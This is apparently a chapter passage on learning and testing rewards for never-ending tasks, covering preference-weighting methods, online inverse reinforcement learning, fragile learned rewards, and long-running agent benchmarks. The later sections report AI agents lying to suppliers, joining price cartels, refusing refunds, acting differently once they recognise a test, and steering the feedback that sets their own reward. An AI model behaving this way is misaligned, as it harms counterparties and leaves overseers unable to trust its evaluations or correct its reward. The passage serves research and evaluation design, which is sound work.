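Instead of choosing a decay, a designer can let a network learn which moments in a clip decided a person's choice. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the plain sum of rewards in the usual choice model with a weighted sum:

$$\text{score of a clip} = \sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to step $t$. The weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip, including the steps after $t$, and the weights sum to 1. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, produces both, and its attention mechanism sets how much each step contributes.

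Kim and colleagues themselves compared clips, then trained agents on the rewards learned from those comparisons. Their method outscored the standard model in both sets of tasks. In four simulated maze tasks, agents averaged 49 points with their method, 20 with the standard model and 59 with the task's own reward. In walking and hopping tasks, agents averaged 84 with their method, 62 with the standard model and 84 with the task's own reward.

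The evidence that the weights found the moments that mattered comes from two plots, not from those scores. In the plots, the weight rises when a simulated ant turns towards the goal or flips onto its back. The method also did well with a scripted judge that counted every step equally, where no moment was decisive. Kim and colleagues think the memory of earlier steps helped there. An equal-weight model with memory averaged only 24 in the mazes, but it used a different kind of network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. *PrefMMT* (2024), a later attention-based model, also relies on example plots as evidence.

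Because the weights need the whole clip, Kim and colleagues drop them when they train the policy and use only $\hat r_t$. This creates a further problem, because the human comparisons determine only the product of weight and reward. Suppose a crash lowers a clip's score by 0.5 and every other step has a reward of zero. A weight of 0.5 with a reward of -1 explains this, and so does a weight of 0.1 with a reward of -5. Without the weights, the second version penalises the crash five times as heavily as the first. The comparisons fit both versions equally well, though the network's training may make one more likely.

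Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, instead train a world model, a network that predicts the next state, and treat the steps it attends to most as the important ones. An extra term in the loss pulls each step's reward towards its importance $\alpha_t$ times the clip's predicted total. On robot-arm tasks, the average normalised success rate rose from 0.56 for the underlying method to 0.66. Spreading the total equally across steps performed about as well as the underlying method, so the choice of steps contributed to the gain. When the extra term outweighed the preference labels, the agent learned nothing.

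The steps that matter most for prediction may not be the ones that matter most to a person. A robot's turn at a junction greatly helps the world model predict where the robot will go next, but the turn may be neither good nor bad. A slow coolant leak hardly affects the next few seconds, yet a plant operator would care a great deal about it. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that they assume the two kinds of importance agree.

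Their formula also depends on the reward offset, which the comparisons don't determine. In a 50-step clip with a predicted total reward of 5, two steps with importance 0.1 and 0.01 get targets of 0.5 and 0.05. Adding 1 to every reward raises the total to 55 and the targets to 5.5 and 0.55. The gap between the targets grows from 0.45 to 4.95, although the new rewards fit the comparisons equally well. Centring the rewards before computing the targets would at least make the result independent of the offset.

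### Evidence on whether learned weights find the right states

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared learned rewards with the true ones in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In a task where a robot arm closes a box, the standard model gave nearly the same reward to every step of a clip. Preference Transformer's rewards varied more but still differed substantially from the true ones. *PRIMT* (2025) reports the same pattern for other models, which can rank whole clips correctly while giving noisy rewards to individual steps.

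Gao and colleagues attribute the flat rewards to training that stops separating two clips once the preferred one is ahead. This overstates the effect, because under the usual choice model the gradient on the difference in total reward shrinks gradually, from 0.5 when the totals are equal to 0.27 when the preferred clip leads by 1 and 0.007 when it leads by 5. The more basic reason is that comparing totals gives little information about how to divide each total among the clip's states.

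The paper's own method uses one expert demonstration to set the weights. For each step in a clip, it finds the most similar expert step, at distance $d_t$, and gives the clip's step a weight proportional to $e^{-d_t/\tau}$. A smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the closest matches. With 200 simulated comparisons, the average success rate over eight robot-arm tasks was 69 percent, compared with 42 percent for the standard model and 39 percent for Preference Transformer. Equal weights did clearly worse than unequal ones. With 200 comparisons from people on two of the tasks, the method reached 56 and 70 percent, compared with 19 and 39 percent for Preference Transformer. The other preference methods had no demonstration, so part of the gain may come from the extra data.

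This method has a serious weakness for a standing task: it gives a crash almost no weight, because an expert demonstration contains no crashes and a crash therefore lies far from every expert step. With $\tau=0.7$, a crash at distance 3 gets less than 2 percent of the weight of an ordinary step at distance 0.2.

In the best-controlled test, *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) trained three small language models on school mathematics problems. They masked one piece of a model's reasoning at a time and measured how far the probability of its final answer fell. Pieces whose masking lowered that probability more got more weight in training. They also tried random weights and inverted weights, with the least important pieces weighted most. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

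| Model | Measured importance | Equal weights | Random weights | Inverted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.9 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

Inverted weights did worst every time, which is good evidence that the measured importance is informative. But weighting by importance beat equal weights by only about one percentage point, and by the end of training only the gain for Qwen2.5-3B was statistically significant. Each setting had three runs.

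Khandoga and colleagues chose mathematics because each problem has a single final answer against which to measure the damage, which an endless task lacks. The nearest substitute, which requires a good simulator, would be to change one action and measure the effect on the long-run average. Any designer who uses learned weights can run the random and inverted controls, because they don't require the task to end.

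### Rare but serious states

Weighting states by frequency gives very little weight to a rare state, however bad it is. Suppose the delivery robot comes within a wheel's width of a stairwell one minute in a million, or about once every two years, and the right reward for such a minute is -100. Predicting 0 there adds $10^{-6} \times 100^2 = 0.01$ to the fitting error. An error of 0.1 in every ordinary minute adds the same amount. A network with limited capacity could therefore completely fail to learn the stairwell penalty if that slightly reduced its error elsewhere.

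This is a good reason to raise the fit weight. White lets the user specify how much each state matters through an "interest function", and the learner weights its errors by frequency times interest. White applies this to estimates of value, but it works for rewards too. An interest of 10,000 in the stairwell would raise its contribution to the error from 0.01 to 100. Showing the network each near miss 10,000 times has the same effect.

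A large weight can't replace missing data, though. After two years the designer may have recorded only one near miss, and the network may learn to recognise the colour of the floor that day instead of the danger. Staged or simulated near misses, or recordings from a whole fleet, would help more than a larger weight.

A large fit weight can also change the score by accident. Suppose one minute in a thousand at the top of the stairs is a near miss worth -100, the rest are ordinary minutes worth 1, and the camera can't distinguish them. The correct average is 0.90. If the designer gives the near misses the same total weight as all the ordinary minutes, the network learns -49.5. The robot will then avoid the top of the stairs altogether, which may be sensible but isn't something the designer decided.

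The value estimate for one state depends on the estimates for the states that follow, and White describes "emphatic" weights that allow for this. If the designer is interested only in stuck minutes and $\gamma=0.9$, the simplest version gives 55 percent of the weight to "stuck" and 45 percent to "working". These are the figures for a robot that starts stuck, since the value of being stuck depends on what happens afterwards. White proves that the standard value-learning update converges with either these weights or the policy's own stationary distribution, but convergence isn't guaranteed for arbitrary weights.

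The near miss lowers the score by $10^{-6} \times 100 = 0.0001$ per minute. A shortcut past the stairs that raised deliveries by 0.02 percent would raise the score by more than that. If that seems wrong, the mistake is in the reward of -100. A designer who thinks a near miss is as bad as losing 10,000 minutes of work should set the reward to -10,000, where everyone can see and dispute that judgement. Inflating the frequency, which is a fact about the robot, would hide it.

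Another way to decide where the reward must be accurate is to weight each state by the long-run loss from choosing the wrong action there. A wrong turn on an open floor delays the robot by a few seconds, while one at the stairwell may destroy it. But the designer has to estimate this loss with the current learned reward. If that reward is 0 at the stairwell, the estimated loss is small, the weight stays low, and the error persists. It is safer to start from a short list of severity classes written by people, such as delay, damage and injury.

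Some concerns about risk can't be expressed as state weights. Suppose one robot loses a minute every day, and another loses 1,000 minutes on one day in every 1,000 and none on the others. Both lose an average of 1 minute a day, but over the worst 1 percent of days, the first still loses an average of 1 minute a day while the second loses 100. This second measure depends on how losses cluster in time, which can't be worked out from the share of time spent in each state. A designer who cares about clustering has to score whole days or limit the chance of a very bad one.

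### What mathematics, data and people can settle

| Choice | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Score weights for a fixed policy under the average reward | Mathematics, given the transition probabilities. Otherwise data |
| Whether positive fit weights change the reward when the network can fit every state | Mathematics: they don't |
| How quickly a weight should fade before an event | Data on the delay between causes and events |
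| Whether learned weights find the states that matter | Data, with random and inverted weights as controls |
| How many late parcels are as bad as one injury | A value judgement |
| Whether one large loss is worse than many small ones with the same total | A value judgement |

The choice of discount factor falls into more than one of these groups. If it represents the chance that the robot will stop or restart, the designer can measure that chance. If it is meant to make learning easier, experiments can show which value works best. But if it expresses how much next year's customers should count compared with today's, data from the robot cannot determine it.

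People's existing choices give some evidence about the value judgements. A depot that has always sent robots the long way round to avoid the stairs has in effect judged that the reduced danger is worth the extra time. But that choice may only reflect habit, or a manager who never saw the accident figures, so the designer should show people how much time is being traded for how much safety and ask whether they accept it. The people who bear the risk may answer differently from those who receive the parcels, and averaging their answers is itself a choice about whose judgement counts.

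## Updating and testing the reward while the agent keeps running

In an episodic task, a designer can collect the data, fit the reward, train the agent, test it and put it to use in separate stages. In a continuing task these stages overlap. The delivery robot's site changes, its wheels wear and its supervisors change their minds, so the designer has to keep refitting the reward while the robot works. The robot's behaviour then affects the data used to fit its next reward.

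Because the task never ends, the learning rule has to use an unfinished run, and the designer has to decide how long to watch before trusting an average. The agent may also get more reward by influencing the feedback than by doing the task, and a reward fitted alongside one agent may fail when another agent learns from it.

### Updating the reward in the middle of a run

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods need at least one complete demonstration before they start learning. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) presents a method that updates the reward after every step of an expert's ongoing run. One of the paper's examples is a firm that wants to infer an investor's preferences from daily trades before its competitors do.

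Their loss for the expert's step at time $t$ is

$$L_t(\theta) = -\gamma^t \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \frac{\lambda\gamma^t}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the reward's parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that maximizes that reward plus a bonus for randomness. The first term is small when this policy is likely to act as the expert did. The second term keeps the parameters close to a prior $\bar\theta$ learned from related tasks, because a single unfinished run contains little data.

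After each new step, the algorithm, MERIT-IRL, does the following:

1. Improve the policy once under the current reward.
2. Simulate the policy from the expert's first state.
3. Simulate it again from the expert's current state, and attach the result to the steps the expert has already taken.
4. Change the parameters by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha_t\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i \nabla r_\theta(\text{completed expert run}) - \sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i \nabla r_\theta(\text{agent's run}) - \tfrac{\lambda(1-\gamma^{t+1})}{1-\gamma}(\theta-\bar\theta)\Big)$$

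As in the average-reward method IPMD, this raises the reward for whatever the expert does more often than the agent. Step 3 is new. Suppose a driver spends the first ten minutes charging the delivery robot. A simpler rule would compare those ten minutes with the agent's first ten and reward charging as if it were the purpose of the job. MERIT-IRL continues the driver's run from a full battery, so it also credits the driver with the extra deliveries that the charge makes possible.

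Liu and Zhu prove that the total "local regret" over $T$ steps grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\log T$. Local regret measures how far each reward is from a point where small changes no longer improve the fit to the steps so far. For rewards linear in their parameters, they also prove that the extra loss compared with the best fixed reward grows no faster than $\log T$.

These guarantees are weaker than they look. The factor $\gamma^t$ shrinks the losses so fast that a learner would still satisfy both bounds if it ignored the expert and kept the prior. The proofs also assume that the state distribution converges to its discounted version, which is generally false, as the delivery robot's state weights showed.

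The experiments are better evidence. Three simulated robots had to hold a target speed, and an investor with a fixed attitude to risk traded 30 stocks. Liu and Zhu learned each prior from 50 related tasks and tested on ten others. The table gives the average return after the whole run, and higher is better.

| Task | MERIT-IRL | Without the prior | Comparing only the steps so far | Learning from the complete run | Expert |
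|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | -215 | -387 | -548 | -209 | -182 |
| Walker | -655 | -892 | -962 | -648 | -634 |
| Hopper | -477 | -670 | -691 | -456 | -422 |
| Stock trading | 387 | 257 | 192 | 390 | 403 |

On HalfCheetah, MERIT-IRL came close to the expert after 400 of the 1,000 steps, compared with about 900 without the prior. In stock trading, it came close after 140 of 252 trading days. Holding a speed resembles a standing task, since any stretch of the run shows the expert's objective. The delivery robot's expert is harder to learn from, because the robot runs for 100 minutes on average before it gets stuck, and the run can't show how to get free until then.

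The factor $\gamma^t$ also gives later steps in an endless run very little weight. At $\gamma=0.99$, step 100 counts 0.37 times as much as the first step, and step 1,000 counts 0.00004 times as much. If the depot changed its priorities in the second week, the learned reward would hardly reflect it. A designer could weight all steps equally or give older steps less weight, but the proofs don't cover either option.

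### When the agent can steer its own reward

MERIT-IRL learns from an expert whom the agent can't affect, but a robot that learns from its own supervisors can affect them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses the consequences. In its main example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives 1. A child who knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

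They define two conditions that a learning process should meet. Let $h$ be the complete history of a run, $\pi$ the agent's policy and $R$ the reward function the process ends up with.

- The process is unriggable if the agent can't change the expected result. From any point in the run, $\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$ is the same for every policy $\pi$.
- The process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on a fact about the environment $\mu$, which the agent can discover but not alter. Formally, $P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$.

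Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent may still be able to manipulate an unriggable one. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it gets 1 if its opponent wins. White and Black remain equally likely to be the rewarded side, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

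Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a grid of 12 cells. The agent could collect money or a stethoscope, each one step away, and lost 0.1 reward for every step. The father was one step away, and the mother, whose answer counted as correct, was two steps away. A standard agent took its reward from whichever parent it asked first, or averaged the two rewards if it asked neither. The table compares this agent with one whose reward was fixed by what the mother would say.

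| What the parents would say | Standard agent's behaviour | Its true return | Return with the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | -0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asks the father because he is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but not known which | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

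In the first row, the agent makes a detour to get an answer it could already predict, and the detour lowers its return under both rewards. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to this kind of certain loss if the rewards are suitably relabelled. In the second row, the agent avoids asking because the answer would lower its expected return from 4.9 to below 1.

Their proofs cover runs of a fixed length, but an endless run can make steering more attractive. Suppose the delivery robot would earn 0.91 per minute under a strict supervisor's rules and 0.95 under a lenient one's, and that waiting outside the lenient supervisor's office would make the lenient rules permanent. At $\gamma=0.99$, the robot would give up at most about four minutes of work to do this. If it maximized average reward instead, even a year's wait would not lower its long-run average.

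One remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that doesn't change what people would otherwise have written. For the delivery robot, supervisors could judge recordings of an older controller, which the new one cannot influence.

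Armstrong and colleagues note that a reward-learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, a designer has to settle much of it in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". This is a serious drawback for a continuing task, because being able to correct the reward later is one of the main reasons to keep learning.

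A designer who accepts some risk can at least check for steering. In an unriggable process, the current expected reward function equals the average of its possible future versions, whatever the agent does. The designer could let two controllers work for a week each, fit a reward to the feedback on each, and score the same recordings with both rewards. If the reward fitted to one controller's feedback consistently gives higher scores, that controller may be influencing the supervisors. The recordings should come from places that both controllers visited, because otherwise the difference may only reflect missing data.

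### Rewards that fail to train a new agent

Even without steering, a reward learned alongside one agent may work only for that agent. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing a learned reward and training a new agent on it from scratch. They call the original agent the sampler and the new one the relearner.

Their main test used HalfCheetah, the simulated runner. A program compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips according to the true reward, with some randomness. Between rounds of comparisons, the sampler trained on the learned reward. The researchers varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward.

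More training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse, so a designer who judged the reward by the sampler alone would have picked the wrong setting. The relearners probably got worse because a well-trained sampler produces mostly good clips. With 8 million steps, the comparisons contained few clips of bad behaviour, which is how a new agent starts, or of the transition from bad to good. A long-running delivery robot creates the same gap in its data as it improves.

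A second test, in a grid of 400 cells, shows the problem more directly. The agent had to stay in the inner of two rooms connected by a narrow doorway. This task has no final success, so it resembles a standing task. The sampler stayed mostly in the inner room, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room, and the network sometimes gave cells there a higher reward than any inner cell. With one reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

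Averaging five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons, removed the failures. Every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers' own performance hardly changed. False peaks tend to occur in different places in different networks. If one network gives an unvisited cell 15 and the other four give it 0, the average is 3, well below the 10 available inside. Averaging wouldn't help if all five networks made the same mistake.

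McKinney and colleagues tested the ensemble only in the grid. In a smaller grid with 100 cells, extra sampler training did not hurt the relearners, so the effect depends on the task. But the failures are serious enough that a designer should train a new agent on a learned reward before relying on that reward for a new controller or machine.

### How long a test must run

Suppose the designer wants to estimate, to within 0.01 and with 95 percent confidence, the share of time the delivery robot spends stuck. If each minute were independent of the others, 3,175 minutes of data would be enough, or just over two days. But a robot that is stuck now will probably still be stuck a minute later, so each extra minute adds less information than an independent one would.

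The calculation has five steps:

1. The robot's long-run stuck share is $p = 0.0909$, so the variance of a single minute, counted as 1 if stuck and 0 if working, is $p(1-p) = 0.0826$.
2. The chance of being stuck in the next minute is 0.90 if the robot is stuck now and 0.01 if it is working. The difference, 0.89, is the correlation between neighbouring minutes. Between minutes $k$ apart, it is $0.89^k$.
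3. Adding up these correlations in both directions multiplies the variance of a long average by

$$1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 0.89^k = \frac{1.89}{0.11} \approx 17.2$$

4. The variance of the average over $n$ minutes is therefore about $0.0826 \times 17.2/n = 1.42/n$.
5. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side, so

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1.42}{n}} = 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 54{,}550 \text{ minutes} \approx 38 \text{ days}$$

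Estimating the difference between two controllers with the same precision takes 76 days with each. Tests also take longer when problems last longer. A robot that gets stuck a tenth as often but takes ten times as long to get free spends the same share of its time stuck, but the test would take about 13 months.

A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can estimate the interval from the log by splitting it into days, calculating the stuck share for each day, and measuring how much these shares vary. For this robot, their standard deviation should be about 0.031, and averaging 38 days reduces it to 0.005, which gives the same interval as the formula.

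A fleet can shorten the wait. Running 38 similar robots independently for one day each gives almost the same precision as running one robot for 38 days. One-day runs won't show a wheel that starts to bend in the third week, though, so at least one robot has to run for the full period.

### A test procedure

An accurate average can still describe a narrow set of conditions, so the designer should vary the conditions as well.

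| Test | What to do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change the start state | Start the robot stuck, with a low battery, or on another floor | Long-run averages still differ |
| Shift the window | Move every cut by half a window, then fit the reward again | The reward ranks the same behaviours differently |
| Run far past the training length | Run for at least ten times the longest training run | Less work per day, or sensor readings outside the training range |
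| Look for loops and idling | List the most repeated circuits and longest pauses, and count parcels | The learned reward stays high while deliveries fall |
| Retrain from scratch | Freeze the reward and train several new agents | The new agents deliver far less than the current one |

The effect of the start state should fade quickly. For the delivery robot, the difference in the chance of being stuck falls to 0.1 percentage points after an hour. If, after several weeks, averages from two start states still differ by more than the uncertainty calculated above, the robot may have entered a trap or settled into separate routines. The designer should then check whether a better policy could get from one routine to the other.

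The window-shifting test applies only if the reward was learned from windows. It catches errors like the one in the alternating robot example, where the reward favoured whichever state came last in the window. The check for loops should count the work actually done, because a robot that repeats a positive loop or stays parked can score well on the learned reward. In the retraining test, the designer should look at the worst new agent as well as the average, since McKinney and colleagues found that some new agents did very well and others very badly under the same method.

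Most of these tests belong in a simulator first, especially retraining, because a new agent begins by making mistakes. The long run also has to happen on the real machine. Ten times the training length is only a starting point for that run, since language-model agents can fail late.

### Language-model agents that run a business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day, ordered stock by email and set prices. The agent's instructions stated the objective, so the benchmark tests how an agent behaves over a long run, not whether it can learn a reward.

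The models of early 2025 could do each part of the job but could not keep doing it reliably. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Even so, its sales stopped after 102 days on average. Tool use fell markedly after about 120 days, partly because fewer runs were still going. There was no clear link between when a model broke down and when its working memory filled up.

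In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if the task had an ending that didn't exist. It tried to stock goods before they had arrived, wrongly concluded that ten days without sales meant failure, and declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charges to the FBI.

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, later lengthened the test to a year and added dishonest suppliers, delayed deliveries and refund demands. According to its *Vending-Bench 2*, the best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), also from Andon Labs, gives these final balances and describes how the models behaved.

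| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion |

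The leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra's balance with an uncertainty of plus or minus $1,074, about the size of its lead over GPT-6 Sol, so that ranking is uncertain. The balance also doesn't show the misconduct, so a reward learned from the balance alone would favour a false price quote that raised it.

The final balance excludes unsold stock, so an agent has a reason to stop restocking near the end of the year. The original benchmark counted stock at its purchase price. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same in a simulation where one agent runs 20 machines for 180 days. Counting stock this way works like the end-state value in clip comparisons, though it leaves out things such as a good relationship with a supplier.

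Shi and colleagues distinguish tests that lengthen the path to a goal from tests of sustained operation, in which costs accrue whether or not the agent acts. Four of the five models they tried did worse than a simple rule-based stock controller. The agents had trouble using feedback to improve their policies, which an agent that keeps running has to do repeatedly. The five models did not include GPT-6 Astra, so the result doesn't show what the strongest models can do.

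Newer models also recognise such tests. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the Vending-Bench paper during its run, suspected that suppliers and customers were fake, and placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale discounts. It came 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). A slide from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), quotes the earlier Fable 5 as reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated.

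This limits what the procedure's tests can show about such an agent. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when told in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 percent). This was one quick experiment on one task, but Anthropic's own audits point to the same problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent in three earlier models. Anthropic said little about how this changed the model's behaviour.

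Testing in the real world avoids some of this, but real tests are often short. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000 and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 sales but lost an average of $203.

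An agent that spent nothing would have won, because in 77 hours a new business pays for its website and advertising but has little time to attract customers. The ranking therefore favours agents that do almost nothing, whereas in Vending-Bench 2 an idle agent runs out of money after 250 days.
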